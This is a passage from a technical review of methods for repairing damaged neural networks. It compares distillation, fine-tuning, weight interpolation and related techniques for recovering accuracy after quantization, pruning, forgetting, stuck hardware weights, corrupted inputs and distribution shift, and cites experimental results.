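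Liu and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, which scored higher in their experiment. They used on-policy distillation with the original 16-bit model as the reference and trained only low-rank adapters. Separate runs used 4,046 tool-use examples and 2,674 science questions as repair data. Distillation raised the quantized Gemma model's tool-use score from 40.21% to 52.58%, just above the original model's 51.55%, while fine-tuning on the correct answers raised it to 67.01%. The test has only 97 questions, so the distilled model got just one more right than the original.

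The 15 points above the original score are new learning, and they came with changes on other tasks. On six general tests, the scores of the model fine-tuned for tool use differed from the original's by 4.1 points on average, compared with 2.0 points for the distilled model, though some of the differences were improvements. Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice for an operator who wants the best score on one task, and distillation is better for one who needs the compressed model to behave like the original.

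### Pruning

Pruning does more lasting damage because the student has fewer weights. When Liu and colleagues pruned half of Gemma's weights, its science score fell from 52.66% to 40.24%, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 55.2%. Distillation on science questions recovered 51% of the lost science score but only 22% of the lost MMLU score. Distillation on tool-use examples recovered 34% of the lost MMLU score. Fine-tuning on science questions restored the science score completely and recovered about as much of the MMLU score as distillation on the same questions, but fine-tuning on tool use lowered the MMLU score slightly further.

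Multiple-choice tests can hide most of the damage from pruning, since a pruned model may still pick out a right answer that it can no longer write. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed 4 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, choosing those that changed their input least. The model's score dropped from 88.1% to 49.0% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems, and from 75.0% to 2.7% on HumanEval, a programming test. They then ran the pruned model up to 64 times on each problem. At least one attempt was right for 91.2% of the word problems and 20.1% of the programming problems. They conclude that pruning makes right answers less likely without erasing them. The evidence is strong for arithmetic but weaker for programming, where most problems remained unsolved after 64 attempts.

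On-policy distillation is well suited to students that still occasionally produce right answers. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed nine layers, about a quarter of the parameters, and repaired the model using the original as the reference and prompts for mathematics, programming and general instructions. Their method raised the average score over eight kinds of task from about 6 to about 50, compared with 75.2 for the original model, a recovery fraction of about 0.64. The repaired model's score was 1.6 to 4.4 times the scores achieved by fine-tuning and distillation on fixed text. Removing the mathematics or programming prompts sharply reduced recovery in that subject, which did not happen in the quantization experiment.

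The main obstacle was repetition. In a trial with 192 prompts, 84% of the pruned model's answers ended in a loop of repeated text. Once text has repeated several times, an undamaged model also predicts more repetition, so the reference's predictions closely match the student's. The average divergence was 0.0014 on repeated text and 0.051 on ordinary text. The distillation loss was therefore lowest early in training, when the student was at its worst, and it rose as the repetition subsided. *ReCal* (2026) describes a more general form of this problem, in which a reference can predict the same next word as a pruned student even though the reasoning up to that point has failed.

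Zhang and colleagues limit the student to short answers while repetition is common and allow longer ones as the student recovers. Training took 8.5 hours, compared with 35.9 hours for a fixed limit of 8,192 tokens, and the scores were within two points of each other. *Right On Q* (2026) uses a simpler schedule for quantized reasoning models, with limits of 4,096 tokens for the first 50 updates, 8,192 for the next 50 and 16,384 after that. The students' repetition faded within the first 100 updates. Its loss combines forward and reverse KL, so the student still gets a strong correction on answers to which it gives far too little probability.

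### Forgetting

A network that has forgotten a skill still has all its weights, and the reference is usually a copy saved before the training that caused the forgetting. Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3.5-9B on science, tool use, mathematics and programming in turn, a longer sequence than the one described earlier, and then tried to recover the science score. Replay, one of the methods they compared, trains the model again on a mixture of data from all four tasks.

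| Version of the model | Science | Tool use | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After science training | 72.6 | 46.4 | 65.3 | 67.3 |
| After all four stages | 59.8 | 67.0 | 51.3 | 58.0 |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 75.1 | 69.1 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Distillation with forward KL | 75.9 | 69.1 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuning on science | 71.8 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Replay | 72.8 | 67.0 | 54.0 | 59.3 |

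All four methods restored most or all of the lost science score without harming the later skills, so this sequence gives little reason to prefer any one of them. The methods differed in the reverse sequence, where the model had lost only one point in tool use. Distillation restored that point, while fine-tuning on tool use lowered the tool-use score from 70.1% to 56.7% and the programming score from 58.7% to zero.

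The programming score fell to zero because the model no longer wrote code in the expected format. The same thing happened in the first sequence, when tool-use training cut the programming score from 67.3% to 9.3% and mathematics training brought it back to 61.3%. Some apparent forgetting is therefore a change in how the model answers, which is much easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

These sequences were single runs. In a shorter experiment with three runs per method, forgetting had lowered the science score from 60.8% to 56.0%. Distillation raised it to 62.5% and fine-tuning to 62.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Replay raised it to 66.2%, and all three methods exceeded the original score. Liu and colleagues note that their method relies on a model's ability to learn from its prompt. If the reference had worked examples in its prompt during training but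 not during the test, that would explain how a student could outscore it.

### Activation similarity as an explanation

Liu and colleagues tested whether distillation works by returning the student's internal activations to the reference's arrangement. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures the similarity between the activations for every pair of tokens in a text, separately in each network. It then compares the two sets of similarities and gives a score from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations does not affect the score, because rotation changes the individual values but not the similarities between tokens.

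Distillation after quantization raised the Gemma model's accuracy by 8 to 12 points and its centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two networks' representations are, by about 0.01. After pruning, accuracy could improve without a rise in CKA. With half the weights removed, distillation raised the tool-use score by 9.3 points while CKA fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

Liu and colleagues then added a penalty during distillation that pushed the arrangement of the student's activations away from the reference's. In the forgetting experiment, a strong penalty reduced CKA from 0.98 to 0.14, and the average gain in science fell from 6.5 points to 2.9. In quantized Qwen models, reducing CKA to 0.33 lowered the gain only from 8.3 points to 6.7. They conclude that realignment contributes to recovery from quantization and forgetting but not from pruning.

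The evidence supports a weaker claim, since four-fifths of the gain after quantization remained even though most of the similarity was gone. Realignment therefore can't be the main cause there. The penalty also gave the student a second, conflicting training objective, which could slow recovery for reasons unrelated to activations. A comparison with an equally strong penalty on something else would help separate these effects.

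### Worst-case differences

Compression can change a network's outputs without changing its average accuracy. In *Discrepancy-Based Knowledge Distillation for Image Classification Restoration*, Mo, Yang and Xiang (2024) quantized three image classifiers to a quarter of their size, and all three kept the same accuracy to the nearest percent. The researchers measured the change in outputs by discrepancy, the largest difference between the original and compressed networks' logits over a range of inputs. They calculated it with reachability analysis, which computes every output a network can produce from those inputs.

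Their repair shifts the reference's logits by half the measured discrepancy, to push the student back in the opposite direction:

target = y_reference − 0.5·δ_max

The student trains to match these targets, and the program recalculates the discrepancy after each pass. The comparison methods were ordinary distillation, which combined the reference's probabilities with the correct labels, and an earlier retraining method also designed to lower the discrepancy.

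| Network | Discrepancy before repair | Discrepancy-based distillation | Ordinary distillation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 11.4 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 26.6 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 17.0 | 3.9 | 1,092.4 | 2.3 |

Ordinary distillation made two of the three networks worse. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a loss on probabilities doesn't control the logits' overall level. Mo and colleagues found that the label term raised the correct logit, and the other logits rose with it to keep the probabilities similar. Such a shift would affect a controller that uses the raw outputs, but not a system that uses only the top answer.

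The discrepancy figures cover very few inputs, because for each data set the researchers slightly varied a single pixel in one image. On the VGG network, the discrepancy-based repair also lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%, while ordinary distillation left it at 66%. Retraining had the lower discrepancy on two of the three networks. The experiment shows that measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in outputs, but the repair is not yet a safe way to correct such a change.

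### Stuck weights

Memristors are electronic components that store a number as their electrical conductance. A grid of them can multiply inputs by weights without moving the weights in and out of memory. As the components age, some become permanently stuck at one value, and the remaining weights have to be adjusted to compensate.

Khan, Han and Sengupta (2026), in *STAR*, simulated such faults and a repair that doesn't need to know where they are. Before the faults occur, the healthy network processes its training images, and the system stores each unit's average activation for each class. The faulty network later retrains on labelled images. For an image of class y, an extra term pulls its hidden layers towards the stored averages:

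R = (1/N) Σ_n ½‖s_n − μ_(y,n)‖²

Here s_n is the set of activations in hidden layer n, μ_(y,n) is the stored average for class y, and N is the number of hidden layers. This is the activation loss described earlier, except that every image of a class has the same target. The idea came from astrocytes, brain cells that help regulate the connections between neurons.

The retraining uses equilibrium propagation, a learning rule suited to this hardware. The network settles into a steady state for each image, then does so twice more while the program pushes the outputs slightly, once towards the correct label and once away from it. STAR adds its pull during these last two phases. Each weight changes in proportion to how much the product of the activations at its two ends differs between these phases, so the hardware doesn't need to calculate gradients separately.

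Khan and colleagues compared retraining that used the stored averages with the same retraining without them. Half of the faults fixed a conductance at zero, and the other half fixed one at twice the normal maximum.

| Network and images | Share of faulty conductances | Accuracy before faults | Retraining alone | Retraining with STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 50% | 97.95 | 68.49 | 94.10 |
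| One hidden layer, MNIST | 90% | 97.95 | 25.68 | 73.21 |
| VGG-5, CIFAR-10 | 9% | 87.42 | 33.07 | 75.86 |
| VGG-5, CIFAR-10 | 13% | 87.42 | 21.89 | 69.97 |
| VGG-5, CIFAR-100 | 8% | 66.38 | 44.05 | 63.30 |
| VGG-5, CIFAR-100 | 12% | 66.38 | 8.29 | 52.43 |

Each weight is the difference between two conductances, so a 50% fault rate affects about 75% of the weights if the faults are independent. Many of those weights still have one working conductance, which training can adjust. VGG-5 tolerates far fewer faults because it is a convolutional network, which applies each weight at every position in an image. The comparison doesn't include the faulty networks' scores before retraining, so the recovery fraction can't be calculated from it.

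STAR also made accuracy vary less between sets of faults. With 10% of the conductances faulty on CIFAR-100, retraining alone averaged 37.8% accuracy even after 50 passes through the data, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points. STAR averaged 63.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On a network without faults, accuracy was only slightly lower with STAR (66.2%) than with retraining alone (66.5%).

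The stored averages replace the healthy network, but at full precision they take up more space than it does. For CIFAR-100 they occupied 23.1 megabytes, compared with 3.9 megabytes for the 4-bit weights. Khan and colleagues reduced the averages to 2 bits each, or 1.45 megabytes in total, with no loss of recovery. Accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 50.7% for the full-precision averages. Reducing them to 1 bit, which records only whether a unit is active for a class, lowered accuracy to 47.2%. The method also avoids running a healthy network on the device during retraining, which conventional distillation would require. However, Khan and colleagues did not compare the method with conventional distillation or test it on physical hardware.

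### Repair by weight arithmetic

An operator who has both the original model and a later version that has forgotten something can combine their weights without any training. The simplest way is interpolation:

W_repaired = (1 − α)·W_base + α·W_tuned

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the later one. Values in between shrink every change from the later training by the same proportion, whether the change was useful or harmful.

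Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, tried to separate the two kinds of change. They take the difference between the two versions of each weight matrix and use singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. They assume that learning the new task produces a few strong patterns and that the randomness of training produces many weak ones, so they delete the weak patterns and add the strong ones, unchanged, to the original weights. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths were 10, 6, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the median would be 1 and the method would keep only the first two, whereas interpolation with α = 0.5 would halve all seven.

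Researchers fine-tuned two small language models on seven tasks each and tested every fine-tuned model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3.

| Average result | Spectral method | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Damage healed | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Damage of 20–40 points healed (3 cases) | 86.3% | 98.1% |
| Incidental gains kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
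| Incidental gains of 20–40 points kept (12 cases) | 80.4% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy on the new task kept | 97.3% | 97.5% |

The healed share is the recovery fraction as a percentage. Both methods kept nearly all of the new skill. The main difference was that the spectral method kept more of the improvements fine-tuning had brought on other benchmarks, while interpolation healed the few cases of severe damage better. In the worst case, medical training reduced Qwen3.5-4B's GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%. The healed shares for that case imply a score of about 82% after the spectral repair and 86% after interpolation. Which method did better also depended on the model. By Abro and Tahir's combined score, the spectral method was better on six of the seven Qwen tasks, but interpolation was better on four of the seven Llama tasks and tied on two.

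Safety behaviour mostly returned as well. Fine-tuning on one task lowered the Llama model's refusals of harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair raised them to 84.0%. In the medical Qwen model, however, fine-tuning raised refusals from 95.0% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered them to 91.5%, below the original rate.

Weight arithmetic takes minutes and needs no repair data, so it is a sensible first attempt at reversing forgetting. It fails if the useful change consists of many weak patterns, which the cut-off would delete. It also can't repair damage from compression or stuck components, because the damaged network cannot store the original weights. Abro and Tahir did not compare weight arithmetic with distillation.

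### Damage that remains after correction

Severe damage can exceed what a given repair is able to correct. Zhan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Repairability*, measured this layer by layer in pruned image classifiers. They pruned one layer at a time, compared its activations with the original network's, applied a correction and compared them again:

relative repairability = (difference after correction) / (difference before correction)

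Despite the name, a lower value means the damage is easier to repair. A value of 0.2 means a fifth of the difference remains after the correction, and a value above 1 means the correction increased it. The correction was much simpler than distillation. It rescaled each channel of the layer so that its activations varied about as much as before pruning, then updated the averages stored by batch normalisation. It needed no labels or gradients, and the measurement used only 128 images.

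Zhan and colleagues used the ratio to decide how much to prune from each layer, removing more where the damage was easier to correct. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy after pruning and correction. Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

| Share of weights removed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| 92.5% | 66.3% | 23.9% |
| 95% | 44.1% | 11.9% |
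| 97.5% | 12.0% | 1.6% |

No way of distributing the pruning across layers helped when 97.5% of the weights were removed, but the distribution mattered a great deal below that level. With 90% removed, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 15.4% when the researchers deleted the smallest weights in the whole network and 38.5% when they used a rule based on the layers' shapes, which did slightly better than relative repairability. At 95%, the shape-based rule did worse because it left some small connecting layers almost intact and pruned the main layers harder to compensate. Pruning 90% of the weights in those connecting layers, instead of none, raised accuracy from 5.6% to 11.6%.

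The point of collapse also depends on the network and the repair. ResNet-34 tolerated more pruning than ResNet-18. Distillation can change every remaining weight instead of only rescaling channels, so it should be able to correct more of the damage, though Zhan and colleagues did not test distillation. It also has limits. *ShortOPD* reports that pruning its language model beyond a quarter of its parameters made the answers incoherent instead of repetitive, and treats that level as the limit of recoverable compression for the model.

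## Recovering accuracy on corrupted inputs by matching clean ones

Corrupted inputs leave a network's weights intact, so paired distillation repairs the student by giving the reference a better input.

### Clean targets for corrupted inputs

Each update begins with a clean input x, such as a sharp photograph. A program makes a corrupted copy c(x), for example by blurring it. The frozen reference processes x and the student processes c(x). The loss is the average difference between their results over the repair data:

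L = E[ d( f_student(c(x)), f_reference(x) ) ]

The difference d can be measured on output probabilities, internal activations or attention maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the result.

The reference stays reliable because it receives only clean photos. If both networks received the corrupted photo, many of the reference's predictions would be wrong. The student would also learn nothing, because two identical networks with the same input have a loss of zero.

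Some corruptions destroy information that training can't recover. Suppose a blurred shape could equally well come from either of two photos, and the reference gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The student receives the same input in both cases, so its loss is lowest when it outputs the average, 0.5. In general, the best possible student outputs the average of the reference's responses to all the clean inputs that could have produced the corrupted one.

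The method doesn't need labels, but it needs a clean and a corrupted version of each training input. Researchers usually create the corrupted versions by computer, so they have to know what the corruption looks like. If a network is already in use and there are no clean copies of its inputs, the training targets have to come from another source.

### Three targets in a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. An extra class token summarises the whole image. At each layer, every token takes in information from the others, and the attention weights determine how much it takes from each. Alexis and colleagues used a transformer that divides an image into 196 patches, and matched all three elements at its last layer:

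L = ‖s_cls − r_cls‖² + (1/P)·Σ_p ‖s_p − r_p‖² + 50·(1/K)·Σ_k KL(A_r,k ‖ A_s,k)

Here s and r are the student's and the reference's tokens, and P is the number of patches. A_k is the attention from the class token to each patch in the k-th of K attention heads, softened with a temperature of 2. The factor of 50 compensates for the small size of the attention term.

The researchers trained a separate student for each distortion, making 25 passes through about 130,000 photos from 100 ImageNet classes. They then fine-tuned each student on labelled photos with the same distortion. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original transformer on the distorted photos without distilling it first. They also tested contrastive inversion, an earlier method that pulls a distorted image's representation towards that of its clean version and pushes it away from those of other images. The table shows percentage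 accuracy on distorted photos.

| Distortion | Fine-tuning only | Contrastive inversion | Distillation, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels removed | 82.9 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| 90% of pixels removed | 78.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
| Moderate noise | 87.5 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| Strong noise | 82.6 | 77.5 | 84.6 |
| Moderate blur | 87.5 | 84.7 | 89.1 |
| Strong blur | 80.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Distilling before fine-tuning added 1.3 to 3.9 points over fine-tuning alone. Some of this gain may come from longer training, because the distilled students had already trained on the distorted photos for 25 passes when fine-tuning began. Contrastive inversion did better on missing pixels, but it started from a different network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

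The gains were often larger on other image collections. The researchers took the students trained on the three strongest distortions and fine-tuned them on new data with the same distortion. STL-10 is a set of everyday photos with only 5,000 training images. With 90% of pixels removed, accuracy on it was 91.0% with distillation and 69.5% without. On CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue samples for detecting tumours, the scores were 76.0% and 56.2%. On blurred images from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the difference was much smaller (97.0% and 95.9%). On the original photos, distilled students given 5–10% of the labels came close to the accuracy that fine-tuning alone reached with all of them.

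Most of the benefit came from matching the class token. Students that matched only this token scored 81.2% with 90% of pixels removed, 84.1% with strong noise and 83.6% with strong blur. Their gains over fine-tuning alone were 72–90% of the full method's gains. The patch and attention terms together added 0.4 to 0.7 points, and adding the attention term without the patch term slightly lowered the score on noisy photos. The reported spreads come from repeating the random distortions at test time, not from retraining the students, so they don't show whether such small differences would recur in a new training run.

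### Matching class activation maps

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, applied paired distillation to convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of grids, or channels, and each channel responds to a different visual pattern. The network's final weights determine how strongly each channel counts towards each class. A class activation map combines them:

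M_c(x) = Σ_k w_k,c · f_k(x)

Here f_k(x) is the k-th channel and w_k,c is its weight for class c. The map has high values where the image contains evidence for that class. On a clean photo of a dog, the map for "dog" might be highest around the head, while on a noisy copy the region of high values may shift or break up.

AR2 compares two of the student's maps with the reference's map for the clean image:

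L = Σ_c [ MSE(M_c(x), M_ref,c(x)) + α·MSE(M_c(x′), M_ref,c(x)) ]

MSE is the mean squared difference, x′ is the corrupted copy, and the sum covers the classes that rank highest for either version of the image. The first term keeps the student's behaviour on clean images close to the original, and the second repairs its behaviour on corrupted ones. Matching the student's two maps to each other worked less well, probably because the student can then reduce the loss by changing its clean map, which was already correct.

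This step changes only the convolutional layers. AR2 alternates it with ordinary training on labelled clean and corrupted images, because matching the maps doesn't directly optimise accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained on corruptions at severity 3 and tested at all five levels, using ImageNet-C and its small-image equivalents, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The table gives the mean corruption error (lower is better).

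| Test set | Before repair | Labelled training only | Best rival method | AR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 94.2 | 82.0 | 40.5 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 73.2 | 69.2 | 61.3 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 76.4 | – | 64.1 | 54.0 |

The comparison with rival methods gives AR2 an advantage. AR2 used 15 separate networks, each trained on the type of corruption it was tested on, while each rival used a single network for all 15 types.

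The results also don't establish that matching the location of attention is what recovers accuracy. In networks of this kind, the average of a class activation map over the image equals the logit for that class, apart from a constant, so matching the maps also matches the logits. A version that matched only the logits would show how much the maps themselves contribute.

### Distillation compared with labelled training

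Training on corrupted images with correct labels can repair a network without any reference, so distillation should be judged by how much it adds. In AR2's CIFAR-10 experiments, labelled training alone achieved only 19% of the reduction in mean corruption error that it achieved with distillation.

An earlier study, *Self-Feature Distillation with Uncertainty Modeling for Degraded Image Recognition* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite balance. It trained a single ResNet-50 on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The same network processes the clean and corrupted copies of each image, and its activations on the clean copy serve as the target for those on the corrupted copy, so there is no separate frozen reference. Labelled training alone raised average accuracy on the corrupted images from 39.2% to 58.4%, about four-fifths of the gain from the full method, which reached 63.4%.

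The two studies used different images, networks and training schedules, which may explain part of the disagreement. The labelled-training baseline for AR2 also looks unusually weak. Labelled training on images with Gaussian noise reduced the network's error score on that noise only from 186 to 166, while AR2 reduced it to 37. Labelled training was a much stronger baseline for Yang and colleagues and for Alexis and colleagues, so it is safer to expect a modest benefit from distillation where labelled data are plentiful.

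Yang and colleagues also added a branch that predicts how hard each part of the activations will be to recover. If E is the squared error in one part and σ is the branch's prediction, the loss for that part is

exp(−σ)·E + 2σ

For a given E, this is lowest when exp(−σ) = 2/E. A part with four times the squared error therefore gets a quarter of the weight, which stops hopeless regions from dominating the training. This is the reverse of the paper's description, which says the branch focuses the network on difficult regions. Removing the branch lowered accuracy on the 15 corruptions from 63.4% to 61.7%.

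### Corruptions absent from training

Yang and colleagues tested their repaired network on four corruptions not used in training. The recovery fractions below use the original network's clean accuracy of 76.8% as the clean score.

| Corruption | Before repair | After repair | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 types used in training (average) | 39.2% | 63.4% | 0.64 |
| Speckle noise | 35.5% | 66.4% | 0.75 |
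| Spatter | 41.9% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Saturated colours | 61.9% | 67.9% | 0.40 |
| Gaussian blur | 49.2% | 58.6% | 0.34 |
| The four new types (average) | 47.1% | 62.9% | 0.53 |

The repair clearly also improved accuracy on corruptions that weren't in the repair data. Accuracy recovered most on speckle noise, probably because it resembles the three types of noise in that data. But it recovered least on Gaussian blur, even though the data included four types of blur, so an operator can't assume that a corruption will be easy to repair just because it resembles one in the repair data.

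These figures don't show how much of the transfer comes from distillation rather than from training on 15 varied corruptions. Another experiment in the study separates the two better. The researchers replaced the 15 corruptions with general-purpose image alterations and trained networks with and without their method. The mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was between 52 and 65, depending on the alterations, and distillation lowered it by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. Most of the protection against unfamiliar corruptions came from the varied training images.

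Repairing a network for one type of corruption usually helps with others, or at least does little harm. The AR2 experiments produced 15 specialised networks for each data set, each repaired for a different corruption. Pairing each network with the 14 corruptions it was not trained on gives 210 scores per data set. On CIFAR-10-C, only 7 scores became worse, 6 of them from the network repaired for low contrast. On ImageNet-C, 72 became worse, by an average of 0.84 points. A specialised network is therefore fairly safe to use if the corruption changes, although it may not help much.

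A reference can also be a different network that already handles corrupted inputs. In *Efficiently Robustify Pre-Trained Models* (2023), Jain, Behl and colleagues trained a small network on general-purpose image alterations and used it to teach part of a much larger one. The small network processes the altered image itself, so this is not paired distillation. To preserve the large network's existing abilities, the researchers gave it separate output layers for clean and altered images and used a copy of the original large network as the reference for the clean ones. At inference, a measure of uncertainty determines which output to use.

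In one test, the method raised a large vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.5% to 58.3%, a recovery fraction of 0.22, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.7%. Distillation from the small network without the separate outputs reached only 53.2%. The method's main advantage is that it trains in about a fifth of the time per image needed by a rival method, which retrained the whole network and scored 55.1%.

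### The cost on clean inputs

A student that learns to handle corrupted images may become worse at clean ones, though the loss was usually small in the experiments that measured it. Yang and colleagues' distillation method lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.8% to 76.2%, whereas training on labelled corrupted images lowered it to 75.1%. Distillation therefore avoided about two-thirds of the loss caused by labelled training.

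After repair, AR2's 15 ImageNet networks misclassified 24.2% of clean images on average, up from 23.9%. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the repair slightly improved clean accuracy. The additional training could explain the improvement, since the repair data included clean images.

The repair's drawbacks depend on how much of the network it changes. Jain and colleagues distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-101 and varied the share of the ResNet-101's parameters that training could adjust.

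| Share of parameters adjusted | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 39.2% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 52.9% |
| 10% | 77.2% | 55.1% |
| 20% | 76.4% | 57.2% |
| 30% | 75.9% | 57.5% |

Adjusting 5% of the parameters gave three-quarters of the largest gain in accuracy on corrupted images and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 0.1 points. Going from 10% to 30% raised accuracy by 2.4 points on corrupted images but lowered it by 1.3 on clean ones. The larger adjustment would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about 35% of incoming images were corrupted.

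### Natural shifts

Blur and noise are easy to simulate, but many real changes are not, such as when a wildlife camera moves to a new forest or a network trained on photos receives drawings. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a student could learn to cope with such changes by reproducing the activations of a reference that copes with them.

The researchers used six large pretrained image networks as references, including CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions and is unusually robust to natural shifts. For each reference, they created a student with the same architecture but random starting weights, then trained it to minimise the distance between its output representations and the reference's on the same ordinary images. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and tested it on familiar and shifted images.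 They used eight data sets, five of them based on ImageNet.

The students performed about as well as the references on familiar images. On shifted images, the researchers compared each network with standard networks that had similar accuracy on familiar images. On the ImageNet-based sets, the students closed only about half the gap between the standard networks and the references. They did even worse on iWildCam (wildlife camera images) and DomainNet (images in several visual styles).

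Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the way individual units learn. They divide the contents of an image into core features, which determine the right answer, and background features, which are unrelated to it. Suppose grass appears equally often behind cows and horses. It offers no help in telling them apart, so a network might be expected to ignore it. But many units output zero when their input is negative, and during training each unit tends to become active mostly for one class. The update to a unit's weight on background feature j is proportional to

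E[ (1 if y is the unit's class, −1 if not) · (1 if the unit is active, 0 if not) · z_j ]

where y is the label and z_j is the strength of the feature in the image. Suppose the two classes are equally common, grass has an average strength of 0.5 in both, and the "cow" unit is active for 90% of cows and 10% of horses. If the strength of the grass is unrelated to whether the unit is active, the result is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.2, so the unit's weight on grass grows. In a purely linear network every unit counts for every image, the two classes cancel out, and the result is zero.

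The grass does no harm as long as it is present. When a cow stands on a beach, the missing grass lowers the unit's input, and if the input falls below zero, the unit stops responding to the cow. The researchers prove that a two-layer network trained on this kind of data has almost no error on familiar data but substantial error on shifted data. They also observed the same contamination in simulations where a network learned to match representations, as in distillation.

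The background features are present throughout training, so this problem differs from missing directions in the repair data. But missing variety could also contribute. CLIP learned from far more varied images than its students did, and a student can match it on ordinary photos without matching it on sketches. The researchers argue against the simplest version of this explanation, that CLIP had already seen images like those in the tests, citing evidence that it stays robust when such images are removed from its training data. But the remaining data are still very diverse, and the researchers conjecture that diversity in pretraining reduces contamination. Their theory explains how the failure can occur but doesn't predict that students should close half of the gap.

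The random starting weights also limit what we can conclude about repair from this experiment. A student that begins as a copy of a robust reference already has its features and doesn't have to learn them from a narrow set of images. It may keep much of the reference's robustness if training doesn't change it too much, but the experiment didn't test this.

### When the reference is wrong too

The ShiftKD benchmark covers cases in which the reference's own training data differed from the test data. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 as the reference on each of five data sets and distilled it into the smaller ResNet-18. Three of the sets tested the student on new visual styles, such as sketches after training on photos and paintings. In the other two, a clue that predicted the label in training became unreliable or reversed in the test.

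Averaged over the five data sets, the student scored 53.8% without distillation and 56.3% with ordinary distillation on outputs, and the reference scored 57.8%. None of the 15 more complex methods had a higher average than ordinary distillation, though two equalled it. Several did better on individual data sets, and the worst scored about 50%, below the student without distillation.

The choice of layer explained some of the failures. On PACS, a dataset with four visual styles, ordinary distillation scored 81.1%. Also matching activations at the last of four stages raised accuracy to 82.1%, but matching them at any of the first three instead lowered it to between 71.7% and 75.7%. Yang and colleagues likewise found that matching early layers gave 4.5 points lower accuracy on corrupted images than matching late ones. Late layers are the better default target for this kind of repair because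 early layers respond to edges and textures, which corruptions and new styles alter.

No method worked well when the data contained misleading clues. In ColorMNIST, handwritten digits belong to one of two groups, and their colour usually indicates the group in the training data but the opposite group in the test. The reference scored 11.9%, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to rely on colour. The student learned to do the same and scored 12.9% with ordinary distillation. Using a reference trained to avoid such shortcuts improved the student by only about one point. Paired distillation works because the clean version of an input lacks whatever causes the reference's mistakes, but here every input contained the colour clue.

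Generic changes to the training images did not solve the problem either. Automatically chosen changes to colour, shape and contrast raised average accuracy over the five sets from 56.3% to 57.3%, but adding random noise lowered it to 45.0%. The test images were not noisy, so the noise made learning harder without preparing the student for the shift in the test images.

The starting weights again made a large difference. On PACS, students pretrained on ImageNet averaged 81.1%, while those with random weights averaged 38.2%. PACS has only about 10,000 images, so a student starting from random weights would struggle even without a shift. The result still favours repairing an existing network over training a new one when there is little repair data.

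## Distillation during deployment, without labels

A camera in fog records no clear version of the same scene, so operators usually can't use paired distillation on a deployed network. Instead, the training targets often come from a network that receives the same foggy image, so the targets may be wrong.

### How wrong targets reinforce themselves

Many test-time adaptation methods use the student's own predictions as targets, called pseudo-labels. Suppose the right answer for a foggy photo is A, but the student gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. If the training program treats B as the correct label, a gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to 0.18, 0.74 and 0.07, which makes the wrong answer more likely. In a real network, the update also changes weights used for other images, so it can cause errors on those images too.

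The update also lowers the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ_i s_i · ln s_i

In this example the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.73. Tent, an early method that many others build on, minimises entropy directly and so pushes the student towards its own top answer. The same process strengthens right answers when most predictions are right, so such methods can raise accuracy.

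A separate teacher slows the process. Its weights are usually an exponential moving average of the student's, with a smoothing factor α (written a in the earlier formula). A wrong target shifts the student's weights, and the average carries part of that shift into the teacher, so the teacher's next target for a similar image is more wrong. A value of α close to 1 slows this feedback loop but doesn't stop it.

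### Re-estimated normalisation statistics

The simplest repair avoids the loop because it has no target. A batch normalisation layer rescales each channel h of a network's activations:

output = γ·(h − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here γ and β are trained weights, ε is a small constant, and μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, which the network stored during training. Fog or noise changes the actual mean and variance, so the stored values no longer match them. The repair replaces the stored values with the mean and variance of the current batch of images and does not change the trained weights.

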